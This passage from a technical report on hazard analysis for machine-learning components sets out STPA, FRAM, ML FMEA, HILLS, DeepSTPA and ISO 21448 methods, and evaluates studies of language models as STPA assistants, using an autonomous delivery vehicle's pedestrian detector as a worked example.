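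STPA also has no natural stopping point. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 UCAs and, with four kinds of scenario for each, 320 loss scenarios. The five commands in the delivery vehicle's table could produce 20 UCAs and 80 loss scenarios. The team can check every combination of command and UCA type, but covering the loss scenarios is harder because any UCA may have many different causes.

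Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check completeness and find gaps. Reviewers can use such a structure to spot an empty category, but it does not reveal missing entries within a category, such as when "pedestrian missed" has an entry for low sun but none for crouching. A workable rule for the delivery vehicle would be to stop when every category has an entry or a written reason for having none, and several new scenarios in a row have led to no new constraint. The team would reopen the analysis whenever the ODD, the model or the hardware changes. This rule limits the effort but does not prove that the list is complete.

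The basic method does not rank its results either. Leveson and Thomas point out that every result traces back to a loss, so the team can rank the results by ranking the losses. That works for a satellite operator who cares more about the satellite than about a day of missing data. It does little to separate the results for a road vehicle, because half of them lead to L1. A guide to STPA from VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, treats prioritisation as an extension to the four steps.

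*Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang et al., 2026), from the carmaker BYD, rates UCAs by severity, exposure and controllability, the three criteria of ISO 26262, before looking for their causes. This reduces the number of scenarios a team has to write, but a low exposure rating, which may be a guess, can remove a UCA from the analysis before anyone has looked for its causes. It would be safer to use the ratings to decide the order of work and keep the low-rated UCAs on the list.

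### FRAM and ordinary variability

STPA works best when the team can identify a specific command to analyze. But some accidents arise from ordinary work in which each step is a little faster, later or less precise than usual. Analysts use Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for such combinations of small variations.

FRAM's basic unit is the function, which is something a person, machine or organisation does. *The Full Set* (Slater, 2025) lists six aspects that describe a function. The table applies them to one of the remote operator's functions, checking the street by video when a stopped vehicle cannot decide whether to continue.

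| Aspect | Meaning | For "check the street by video" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A stopped vehicle requests help |
| Output | What it produces | A decision to restart or wait |
| Precondition | What must be in place first | A working video connection |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The operator's attention |
| Control | What guides or limits it | The company's checklist |
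| Time | When it has to happen, or how long it may take | Other vehicles are waiting |

The analyst describes the other functions in the same way and connects them wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of another. The analyst then notes how each output varies in normal operation, particularly in timing and precision, and follows the connections to see where variations amplify each other and where they cancel out. The last step is to look for ways to monitor or limit the dangerous combinations.

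Suppose one operator looks after ten vehicles. On most afternoons, each vehicle sends two help requests an hour, and a careful check takes a minute, so the operator is busy for 20 minutes of each hour. When the sun is low, the detectors misclassify more shadows as pedestrians, and each vehicle sends eight requests an hour. Checking all 80 requests carefully would take 80 minutes, so to keep up, the operator has to finish each check in 45 seconds without a break. This is not hard, because nearly all the objects really are shadows.

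The glare also makes the video harder to read. When the operator presses "restart", the brake controller ignores the object it stopped for, because otherwise the vehicle would never leave. Sooner or later, the operator will mistake a crouching person for a shadow and send the vehicle towards them.

No function in this scenario goes far outside its normal range. The detector is conservative, the operator is efficient, and the restart command does what the engineers intended. The low sun affects several functions at once, and the operator's shortened check passes the effect from one to the next. The analysis suggests damping this variability by scheduling a second operator for the hours of low sun, or by limiting a restarted vehicle to 1 m/s until it has passed the object. At that speed, the vehicle can stop within 0.6 m of a new braking command, and both the operator and the person in front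 of it have time to react.

An STPA team would also have found "the operator commands a restart when a pedestrian is in the path", but it might have listed the cause as "the operator misjudges the video" and recommended better training. FRAM adds the workload calculation because its table prompts the analyst to consider resources and time even when nothing has gone wrong. It is worth the extra effort where people adapt to changing conditions, where several functions draw on one limited resource, or where one condition affects many functions at once. It adds little to the analysis of the link between the brake controller and the brakes, which has one command and a known delay.

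Slater argues that neither STPA nor FRAM is sufficient for complex systems that include people, and that analysts should combine them. He bases this on the history of safety methods and offers no trial in which a combined analysis found more than a careful STPA. An engineer with limited time should do the STPA first, then use FRAM for the interactions that STPA leaves unexplained.

### A survey of STPA for learning-enabled systems

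By 2023, STPA was popular for autonomous systems, but few analysts had applied it to the process of developing a learned component. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or its underlying accident model, together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems or autonomous robots. They found 144 papers. They removed those that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59, and then removed duplicates and papers that did not really combine the two subjects, which left 31.

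Most of the 31 papers are about vehicles. Eleven deal with road vehicles, five with ships, one with drones and one with underwater craft. The rest cover subjects including collaborative robots, a crane and a smart television. All 31 derive safety requirements, four also derive test cases and four propose new architectures. Seventeen modify STPA or combine it with another method, such as fault trees or model checking, which suggests many analysts found basic STPA insufficient for their needs.

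Of the 31 papers in Qi and colleagues' table, only two model both development and operation. The other 29 start with a finished system in use, so an analyst can record that the detector misses pedestrians but has no place in the diagram for the dataset requirement that omitted low sun. Qi and colleagues had a reason to look for this gap, because it motivates their own extension, DeepSTPA, but readers can check the count against the table. A larger doubt is that their search included papers on autonomous robots in general, and some of those robots may have had no training process worth modelling.

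Five papers treat security as well as safety, mostly with variants such as STPA-Sec. They include both of the papers that model the development process, perhaps because an attacker can reach a system through its data and updates before it is switched on. The table may undercount papers that treat security, because it lists only safety for two of the ship papers that have "safety and security co-analysis" in their titles.

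Later work has brought STPA closer to ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a fault. Zhong and colleagues list several examples, which by their summary are about how driving functions behave in traffic. One group analysed an adaptive cruise control system, found 33 UCAs and derived constraints for the whole vehicle from them. Another used STPA to guide an automated search through the states of a driving system in uncertain surroundings, and a third combined STPA with the risk ratings of ISO 26262. Much of the other recent work is about which people or tools fill in the analysis tables.

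### Language models as assistants

STPA produces long, regularly structured tables that are tedious to fill in, so the task is an obvious use for large language models. Researchers have been testing the models on it since early 2023.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to analyse two systems with STPA, one for automatic emergency braking and one for managing electricity demand. Published analyses by human experts served as baselines. They tried three approaches. In the first, they asked ChatGPT for an STPA of the system. In the second, they led it through the steps without commenting on its answers. In the third, which was the most laborious, experts examined each answer and used it to write the next question.

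The single request produced some new UCAs but missed some that the human experts had found. Both stepwise versions found every UCA in the human baseline and additional ones, and the version with expert feedback found the most. The comparison is weak for braking, because the baseline had only four entries for that command, one of which is little more than a statement that braking for too long or too short a time causes a hazard. The study also compared only UCAs and did not continue to loss scenarios.

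A second experiment on the electricity system tested the wording of the prompts. A prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA raised the proportion of correct answers by 9 percentage points compared with no guidance. But it produced on average 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per command than a general prompt telling ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The choice of prompt may therefore depend on whether a team wants more correct UCAs or a higher proportion of correct answers. For finding hazards, the number of correct UCAs usually matters more, because an engineer can delete a wrong entry faster than think of a missing one.

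Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini working alone on STPA and FRAM. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. Both models failed to apply systems thinking and did not build on their earlier outputs. These failures are serious in STPA because a scenario is useful only if it connects to a UCA and, through it, to a hazard and a loss. They also fit the 2023 result that a single unguided request does worst. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, chose interactive prompting instead of leaving the models to work alone.

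Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much higher scores in 2025. They note that two earlier evaluations had found about half of the outputs correct, or fewer. They gave GPT-4o a picture of the control structure of an aircraft's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 UCAs and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then rated the answers:

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
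|---|---|---|---|
| 50 UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is hard to believe, because GPT-4o used hazards that belonged to other systems in 22 of the 50 scenarios. The hazards came from a single chapter of the STPA handbook, which takes its examples from several kinds of system, so the list also included a satellite that cannot collect data and a nuclear power plant that releases dangerous materials. In one scenario, a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection, and the raters counted this as correct and useful in an analysis of aircraft brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend these ratings by arguing that a scenario may link directly to a hazard without a UCA, which is true, but the hazard still has to belong to the system being analyzed.

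The test also had no human team doing the same task, so it does not show how many important UCAs the model missed. The handbook is public and may have been in the training data, as the researchers acknowledge. Their smaller experiment on links is more convincing. They asked the model which hazards lead to which losses in five handbook examples, 75 pairs in all, and it found every link that the handbook contains. It also proposed others, some of them reasonable, such as a link between the needless exposure of a non-patient to radiation and injury to a non-patient, which the handbook omits. An engineer can check a proposed link in a few seconds, so false alarms waste little time.

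Other developers have concentrated on the early steps. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025) describes a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters that extracts losses, hazards and constraints from documents describing how an aircraft system will operate. A second set of models checks the extracted sentences. One detects incorrect sentences with about 89% accuracy, and another identifies the error with about 83% accuracy. Such an extractor can only find hazards that the document implies, so it reduces clerical work more than it extends the analysis.

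By 2026, the more promising designs no longer relied on the language model for completeness. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates one slot for every combination of controller, command and unsafe control action (UCA) type. The model must fill each slot with a UCA or a reason why none applies, so it cannot skip a type by accident. Further checks flag vague words such as "adequate" or "timely" and compare cited standards with a reference list.

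One comparison tested five language models on automatic emergency braking, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe control actions (UCAs) per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, although the slots ensured that both considered all four UCA types. The slots depend on the control structure, which each model generated itself, so a model that proposes few controllers and commands has few slots to fill. An automated analysis can therefore also suffer from a control structure that is too coarse. The comparison measured thoroughness by counting UCAs and themes, without a human analysis for reference, and the 183 entries may contain many repetitions.

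Eight of DeepSeek-V3's answers broke off in the middle, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable". A reviewer can discover this from the tool's log, but in the finished table a broken answer may look much like a considered judgement that no hazard exists. An assessor should therefore check the "not applicable" entries at least as carefully as the others.

Explicit rules for the task seem to help. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe control action, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. With 21 rules specific to the tool's work, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

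They also applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as a change of model version between two runs, or a manipulated system description that steers the analysis. When they had models repeat this self-analysis, a strong pair of models covered all eight of the resulting principles and a weaker pair only three. They conclude that model ability is the limiting factor. Their data make this less clear, because the weaker pair covered six of the eight when it received no rules, and the count depends on matching keywords. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) also uses STPA to study such tools, looking at the engineer as well as the software, and recommends validating the output and training the engineers who use it.

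A sensible division of labour for the delivery vehicle would have the engineers draw the control structure, code create the 20 slots and a language model suggest entries. The engineers should write their own entries first, so that the model's suggestions add to their thinking instead of replacing it. They also have to describe the system in enough detail. A model given only "the brake controller receives an object list" is unlikely to find the crouching pedestrian scenario, because it depends on the three-frame rule.

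## Analysing the training pipeline and the model's internals

When the delivery vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun, its log contains a camera image and an object list that omits the pedestrian. An engineer can reconstruct what happened on the street from these records but still not know what to repair, because very different development mistakes can cause the same omission.

| Mistake in development | What the team finds when it looks | Remedy |
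|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked for low-sun images | The archive contains almost none | Collect them |
| A cleaning script discards overexposed images as corrupt | The archive contains them, but the training set does not | Change the script |
| Annotators overlooked pedestrians in the glare | The images are there, but the labels are missing | Label them again |
| The training objective gives rare conditions little weight | The detector does badly even on low-sun images from its own training set | Change the weights |
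| The model shrinks the image too much | The detector misses distant pedestrians in any light | Change the architecture |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. If annotators overlooked people in the glare, giving them 10,000 more low-sun images to label will reinforce the detector's tendency to ignore such people.

This problem is one reason Qi and colleagues extended STPA into DeepSTPA. They argue that information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the root cause in a conventional system, but not in a learned component.

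*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) offers a flowchart for the search. Engineers start from an observed failure and ask in turn whether they could address it by changing the requirements, the dataset, the model, its features or the training procedure. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) recommends combining this backward search with a forward one. In the forward search, engineers start from possible weaknesses of the model and ask which safety goals those weaknesses could violate. The paper's example is also a pedestrian detector, which must correctly detect each pedestrian in the critical range within any sequence of N images. For the delivery vehicle on a dry road, N would be 10.

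### Training as a production process

Factories use process FMEA to find out how a production step, such as drilling or painting, can spoil the product. In *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the autonomous-vehicle company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland apply it to training, with the model as the product. Their ML FMEA divides the work into eleven steps and lists at least three possible failures for each, with countermeasures. The table gives one failure per step.

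| Step | Possible failure | Suggested countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team requests too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays leave the model with outdated data | Check data quality on arrival |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data get through | Check structure and data types automatically |
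| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning |
| 6. Train model | The model memorises its training data | Train and test on different parts of the data in turn |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings degrade performance | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody can return to the previous version | Build in a rollback |
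| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative | Test in real conditions |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

The order puts deployment before validation, so assessors should not follow it too literally. Schmitt and colleagues ask for performance thresholds that a model must meet before deployment, but the delivery company should also finish step 10 before the detector controls a vehicle on a public street.

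The suggested countermeasures vary in quality. Schmitt and colleagues recommend asking for data from particular seasons, times of day and weather conditions, which would directly address missing low-sun images. But for incorrect data scaling, their template suggests automating the design of input features, and an automated tool can consistently repeat a scaling error. A team should therefore treat the template as a list of prompts and provide its own justification for each countermeasure.

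None of the eleven steps is dedicated to labelling. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a "Step 5" to cover this, in which the team constructs ground truth (the answers a model learns from) or reward signals (which replace labels when a model learns by trial and error). It also adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at system level. For the delivery vehicle, the training team would learn about the 1 s limit on late braking in Step Zero, before anyone requests an image.

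The 2025 version used the severity, occurrence and detection columns of process FMEA unchanged. In a factory, occurrence usually refers to the proportion of parts with a defect, but a training pipeline has no obvious equivalent of a part. For missing low-sun images, occurrence could mean how often teams forget to request them, how often the sun is low, or how often the detector then misses someone. The 2026 version introduced criteria tailored to machine learning to resolve ambiguities that arose in applying the traditional ones.

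A team can also write its own criteria. For the delivery vehicle, they might look like this on a scale from 1 to 10, with invented values:

- Severity depends on the worst loss the fault can cause. A severe injury gets a 9 and a late delivery a 3.
- Occurrence is the proportion of dataset releases with the fault. One in 50 gets a 2 and one in five a 6.
- Detection depends on where somebody would notice the fault. An automatic check in the same step gets a 2, a later test before release a 5, and discovery only in operation a 9.

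With these criteria, the entry for the missing images could read:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | The request does not mention low sun |
| Cause | It asks for "daylight", so the crew drives from 10 am to 3 pm in June |
| Effect on the detector | Pedestrians' scores fall below the threshold in low sun |
| Effect on the vehicle | Braking starts more than 1 s after a pedestrian becomes visible (H1) |
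| Current control | Overall miss rate on test images from the same drives |
| Ratings | S = 9, O = 6, D = 9; RPN = 486 |
| Action | Request a minimum number of images for each range of sun angles and report the miss rate for each range |
| Ratings after the action | S = 9, O = 2, D = 5; RPN = 90 |

The detection rating starts at 9 because the test images have the same gap as the training images. Adding a few low-sun images to the test set would hardly help. If the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in 200 low-sun images and 1% in the other 99,800, with one pedestrian per image, the low-sun images raise its overall miss rate only from 1% to 1.06%. The severity rating stays at 9 because a missed pedestrian is just as serious after the action as before.

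Schmitt and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the method still needed a proof of concept. By 2026, they described it as proven in practice and illustrated the new stages with an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. These examples show that engineers can use the method on real projects. Researchers would need to test it against an ordinary checklist, using comparable teams, to find out whether it catches more faults.

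### Why equal scores can mislead

After the action, the low-sun entry has an RPN of 90. Suppose another entry in the worksheet concerns duplicate images, which slow down training and sometimes delay a software update, so that a few parcels arrive late. Its ratings are S = 3, O = 6 and D = 5:

9 × 2 × 5 = 90

3 × 6 × 5 = 90

A team that works through the list by RPN would consider these two faults equally urgent. But suppose the company regards one severe injury as being as bad as 10,000 late deliveries, and the two faults are equally likely to cause their respective losses. Using the occurrence criteria above, the relative risk per dataset release is:

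missing low-sun images: 1/50 × 10,000 = 200

duplicate images: 1/5 × 1 = 0.2

The first risk is 1,000 times as large as the second. The RPN doesn't reflect this because it treats a severity of 9 as only three times as bad as a 3. If each rating runs from 1 to 10, there are 21 combinations of ratings with a product of 90, and their severities range from 1 to 10.

A better detection rating can also make a fragile model look safer than it is. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) rates a model for finding lesions in cancer patients' scans. It cautiously assumes that the model lacks robustness and assigns ratings of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, giving a risk priority number (RPN) of 240. A check that improved the detection rating to 5 would halve the RPN without making the model any less fragile. The check is worthwhile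 only if someone can act on its warning in time.

According to ReliaMag's trade guide *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority because of such mathematical problems. Action Priority uses a table that lists the urgency of each combination of ratings. A simpler rule for the delivery vehicle would be to sort entries by severity first and require a written decision on every entry with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

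### Hazard analysis of datasets

Before the team requests images, it has to decide which gaps in the dataset would be dangerous. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert observe that most techniques for checking datasets compare the number of examples of each attribute with an expected number, without considering how a shortage would affect safety.

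Suppose the delivery vehicle's dataset contains 40 images of orange parked cars and 200 of pedestrians in low sun. The shortage of pedestrian images matters more, although a count would flag the orange cars first. That shortage leads to H1, whereas the vehicle stays in its mapped lane and brakes the same way for a car of any colour.

Carter and colleagues suggest an FMEA of the data to find such differences. The analysts start from the system's hazards, the requirements for the data and the planned data sources. For each attribute or source, they consider how a missing or incorrect entry would affect the model and, through it, the system. They do this before collection begins, so that they can spend the budget on the attributes that matter most for safety. If a gap remains, the team can fill it with synthetic images or add a requirement elsewhere, such as a lower speed in low sun. The team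 should report any gap it cannot close to the certification authority.

They point to CV-HAZOP as a model for such a table. It is a catalogue of 1,469 entries by computer vision experts on what can go wrong for a vision system. They present their own method as a proposal for discussion and have not tested it on a project. Its main advantage is timing, because requesting another thousand low-sun images costs much less while data collection is still under way.

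### HILLS: guide words for data and layers

HILLS is an extension of HAZOP by Qi and colleagues. Its three levels are the complete system, the lifecycle of the learned component and the inside of the model. At the second level, the nodes are development activities such as data collection, labelling, preprocessing and the choice of training settings.

Guide words from the chemical industry need new meanings for machine learning. "Less", which means too little water in a pipe, means too little data in a dataset. Qi and colleagues redefined three guide words and added five. The examples in the table are for the delivery vehicle.

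| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The labelling guide covers people on foot but not in wheelchairs |
| Less | Smaller amount of data | 200 low-sun images instead of 5,000 |
| More | Large amount of data | Half of all images show the same street |
| Wrong | Wrong setting or value | Label boxes sit 20 pixels too far left |
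| Invalid | Invalid value or data flow, possibly in conflict with other components | Camera and map use different clocks |
| Incomplete | Incomplete value | The lower half of an image is missing |
| Perturbed | An external attacker changed the data | Someone tampered with the labels |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | A shape in the glare could be a person or a post |

"Incapable" is a particularly useful addition because it makes the team decide what to do with images that even people cannot interpret. If annotators label a doubtful shape as background, they may teach the detector to ignore a person.

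Qi and colleagues call the problems they find at the lower two levels latent hazards, because a problem such as a wrong label cannot injure anyone by itself. In their underwater vehicle example, human error causes the lifecycle-level deviation "wrong label", and the resulting latent hazard is low prediction accuracy. At system level, the vehicle may then misclassify an object and follow an erratic path into an unsafe area. The remedies include checking the labels and requiring a minimum accuracy for critical objects.

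The third level treats each layer of a small model, or each block of layers in a larger one, as a node. One entry for feature extraction records that unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image, can lose information. Qi and colleagues assume that problems are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so a team may skip the third level if it has found and mitigated all hazards at the levels above. This is a sensible way to save effort, although a team cannot be sure that it has found every hazard at those levels.

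Connecting the levels is the weakest part of HILLS. Qi and colleagues look for matching or related guide words, so "no localisation" at the lifecycle level may have a causal link with "no action" at the system level. For the delivery vehicle, "less low-sun images" leads to "late pedestrian report", but the words "less" and "late" don't reveal that link. They acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective and that their approach works only in the ideal case of identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network that would express the links as probabilities, but its numbers are only illustrative. In practice, an engineer still has to trace each latent hazard to a vehicle-level hazard by hand.

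### Developers as controllers

DeepSTPA adds developers and their decisions to STPA's control structure. Its case study is an automatic emergency brake trained in simulation, where the software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total reward. In the extended control structure, the reward function is a command from the developer to the training process, and that command can be unsafe.

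The first unsafe control action in the case study is an incomplete reward function, in which the developer has forgotten a secondary goal. Suppose the delivery company trained a brake controller with a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian and no other reward or penalty. The controller would receive no penalty for unnecessary braking, so the vehicle would learn to stop for every shadow, which leads to H2 and H3.

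The developer therefore adds a penalty of 1 for each needless stop. If p is the probability that an object is a pedestrian, and braking always prevents the collision, the vehicle should brake when:

100 × p > 1 × (1 − p), so p > 1/101, or about 1%

With a penalty of 10 for a needless stop, the threshold would rise to 10/110, or about 9%. A developer who changes this penalty to make deliveries smoother also changes how sure the vehicle must be before it brakes for a person. The safety team should review the penalty, but an analysis that starts with the finished vehicle may not reveal it.

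*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to a highway driving system whose perception, navigation and planning modules are trained together. It divides the system's lifecycle into information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. Of the 14 unsafe control actions it presents, 11 occur before deployment. One of these is using training scenes that lack the high contrast at tunnel entrances and exits, a gap that resembles the delivery vehicle's problem with low sun. Another is using a training objective that favours efficient cruising over safe merging.

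They also list several possible causes for a single failure. If the system overlooks small debris on the road, the training data may contain too few examples, the labels may be poor, or the network may be unable to pick out small objects. Each cause leads to a requirement for the dataset, the labelling standard or the architecture. The delivery team needs to distinguish between causes in this way when it finds an empty object list.

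A control structure also helps the team analyse feedback. Suppose the delivery company's server selects images for engineers to review if a detection score was just below the threshold. The engineers will see many ambiguous shadows, but they will never see an image of a pedestrian whose only score was close to zero. ML FMEA also includes a feedback step, but STPA makes this gap easier to spot because the team has to compare the information each controller needs with the information it receives.

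### Do layer-level entries predict failures?

Qi and colleagues qualitatively compared DeepSTPA with a published STPA of an emergency brake. They rated STPA's coverage of hazards and causes as partial and DeepSTPA's as comprehensive, but gave no hazard counts. They reason that a larger control structure contains more commands and can therefore produce more unsafe control actions. This is true, but adding irrelevant components to the structure could have the same effect.

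They rated DeepSTPA's cost and complexity as high and STPA's as low. Kou and colleagues, who also used verbal ratings, rated the cost of both STPA and UniSTPA as high. Because the two groups disagree about the cost of ordinary STPA, their ratings are a poor basis for choosing between the extensions. Kou and colleagues also selected their 14 examples to illustrate UniSTPA's broader coverage, so the high proportion from early stages does not measure how much an ordinary STPA would miss.

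The entries about model layers need the most scrutiny. One unsafe control action that DeepSTPA lists is a kernel or stride that is too large. A convolutional layer moves a small window, the kernel, across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels the window moves at each step. Qi and colleagues argue that if either is too large, the layer extracts too little information.

Suppose a pedestrian at 25 m is 64 pixels tall and 20 pixels wide in the image. If the layers' strides together shrink the image by a factor of 8, the pedestrian covers 8 × 2.5 cells. With a factor of 32, the pedestrian covers only 2 × 0.6 cells, so the delivery team can predict that this version will miss more pedestrians at that distance. The team can test this by training both versions and comparing how many they miss.

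The argument about the kernel is weaker. In principle, a larger kernel can compute any function a smaller one can, because training can set the weights at its edges to zero. A large kernel alone therefore does not make the model lose information.

Other entries mostly restate textbook advice. DeepSTPA lists poor generalisation and inefficient use of training examples among the causes of errors in the brake's estimates of future reward. Its remedies include reusing stored experiences during training and balancing new actions against familiar ones. But the case study's control structure already includes a store of past experiences and a policy for choosing between new and familiar actions, so a safety requirement to include them adds little unless it also states how to configure them and which failure that should prevent.

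Researchers could test these methods fairly by hiding known faults in a training pipeline, such as shifted labels or a filter that discards overexposed images. One team would look for the faults with one of the methods and another with an ordinary checklist, and the researchers would count the faults each team found and the hours it spent. The case studies of HILLS, DeepSTPA and UniSTPA include no such comparison.

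Until there is better evidence, the delivery team should spend most of its time on data, labels and the training objective, where it can often confirm a suspected fault by looking at the images or the numbers. It should add an entry about a layer of the model only if it can predict which images the detector will fail on, and it should then test the detector on those images.

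## Tracing perception errors to hazards

Even with better training data, the detector will make errors, and most of them will be harmless. If it misses a pedestrian 60 m away but detects them before the vehicle is within its stopping distance of 15 m, the vehicle still stops in time. The same error at 20 m can injure someone. The team therefore has to trace how each kind of perception error affects the vehicle's movement, then look for the circumstances that produce the dangerous ones.

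### Which errors matter at which distance

The table sorts the detector's possible errors into six kinds, on the assumption that the brake controller ignores pedestrians whose reported distance is more than 25 m. Without this cutoff, the vehicle would brake for people at the far end of the street.

| Error | Example | Pedestrian 60 m away | Pedestrian 15 to 25 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No report | Harmless if a report follows by 15 m | Each missed frame uses up 1 m of the margin |
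| Invented | A shadow becomes a "pedestrian" | The controller ignores it | Needless braking |
| Misplaced | The report puts the person too far away or to one side | Usually shrinks as the vehicle approaches | Can delay or prevent braking |
| Misclassified | The report says "plastic bag" | Leaves time for a correction | Dangerous if the controller drives over bags |
| Late | The report arrives 0.3 s after the image | Harmless | Uses up 3 m of the margin |
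| Unstable | The position jumps between frames | Harmless | Can make a standing person seem to walk away |

A first report at 15 m is just in time. If it comes at a distance d between 5 m and 15 m, the vehicle hits the pedestrian at:

v = √((10 m/s)² − 2 × 5 m/s² × (d − 5 m))

This gives 5.5 m/s for a report at 12 m and 8.4 m/s for one at 8 m. Even a report that comes too late to prevent the collision makes it less severe.

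Distance errors can use up the margin even if the detector misses no frames. If the detector overestimates distances by 40%, a pedestrian who appears to be 25 m away is really 17.9 m away. The margin shrinks from 10 m to 2.9 m, which leaves room for only two missed frames. Direction errors are often less serious. An error of 1° shifts a pedestrian's apparent position by 1 m at 60 m, but by only 0.26 m at 15 m. If the vehicle is 1.2 m wide, someone standing in front of its centre may appear to be outside its path at first, but not by the time it has to brake.

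Even small jumps in a person's detected position can be dangerous. At 10 frames per second, a sideways jump of 0.15 m between two frames looks like movement at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk. A controller that estimates velocity from two frames may predict that a person standing still will be out of the way in time.

When the perception system detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the hazard depends mostly on the traffic behind the vehicle. If the vehicle brakes fully from 10 m/s, and a driver following at the same speed reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard, the driver needs a gap of at least 15 m to avoid a collision.

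A wrong label matters only if the controller would act differently on the correct one. The controller here brakes for cyclists as it does for pedestrians, so confusing the two is harmless. The team should list the pairs of labels that lead to different behaviour and test those confusions first.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides the scenarios within the ODD into four areas, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*:

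| Area | Scenarios | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A pedestrian on a dry road at noon |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pedestrian in front of a low sun |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A pedestrian behind steam from a drain, before anyone has thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An untested mixture of shadows that the detector handles well |

To reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3, the team looks for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. Examples of insufficiencies include poor detection at low contrast and a definition of "pedestrian" that omits people in wheelchairs.

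The team can start with a known weakness of the detector and search the ODD for conditions that expose it. For a detector that needs contrast, these include glare, fog and a dark coat on dark asphalt. The team can also start with a condition in the ODD and trace its effects through the camera, the detector and the controller in turn. Either way, it has to check whether the resulting error could create a hazard on the street. Glare at noon from a shop window, for example, is a triggering condition only if a pedestrian can be in the affected part of the image while the vehicle is approaching.

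Once the team has found that low sun is dangerous, it can change the function. At 7 m/s, the stopping distance is:

7 m/s × 0.5 s + (7 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) = 3.5 m + 4.9 m = 8.4 m

The detector now has about 2.4 s to first report a pedestrian who becomes visible at 25 m, compared with 1 s at full speed. If tests show that the detector never needs more than 1.5 s in low sun, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1 without any change to the model.

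Area 3 is harder because nobody can count the scenarios in it. Varied test drives and simulations can uncover unknown scenarios, but if a team finds none for a month, the reason may only be that it kept driving the same streets.

Patel and colleagues reviewed research on the standard that was published between 2018 and 2023. They reduced 1,014 search results to 51 papers, although they report removing 44 of 96 papers in the last step, which would leave 52. They excluded some of those 44 because they judged that the papers added little, so other reviewers might have kept a different set.

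The papers describe many methods for finding hazards, including STPA, Bayesian networks and extended fault trees, but there is much less evidence that these methods work outside the papers' own examples. One study of camera detection in bad weather covers only fog, and others rely on an accident database limited to Germany. Several proposals were applied to only one use case or were not tested in real traffic.

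Patel and colleagues identify two main gaps: the neglect of human behaviour and the lack of common criteria for judging safety measures. Their own comparison of methods also lacks common criteria. It describes benefits and difficulties but gives no measured results, so an assessor cannot tell from it which method finds the most triggering conditions.

### Prompts for each stage of vision

CV-HAZOP, the catalogue that Carter and colleagues recommend as a model for analysing datasets, gives teams prompts for finding triggering conditions, so they rely less on memory.

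*CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, treats vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and enters a camera, and an algorithm interprets the image. Information can get lost at every stage. The paper divides this chain into seven locations and describes them with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. It combines each parameter with 17 guide words, of which seven are standard, five concern space and five concern time.

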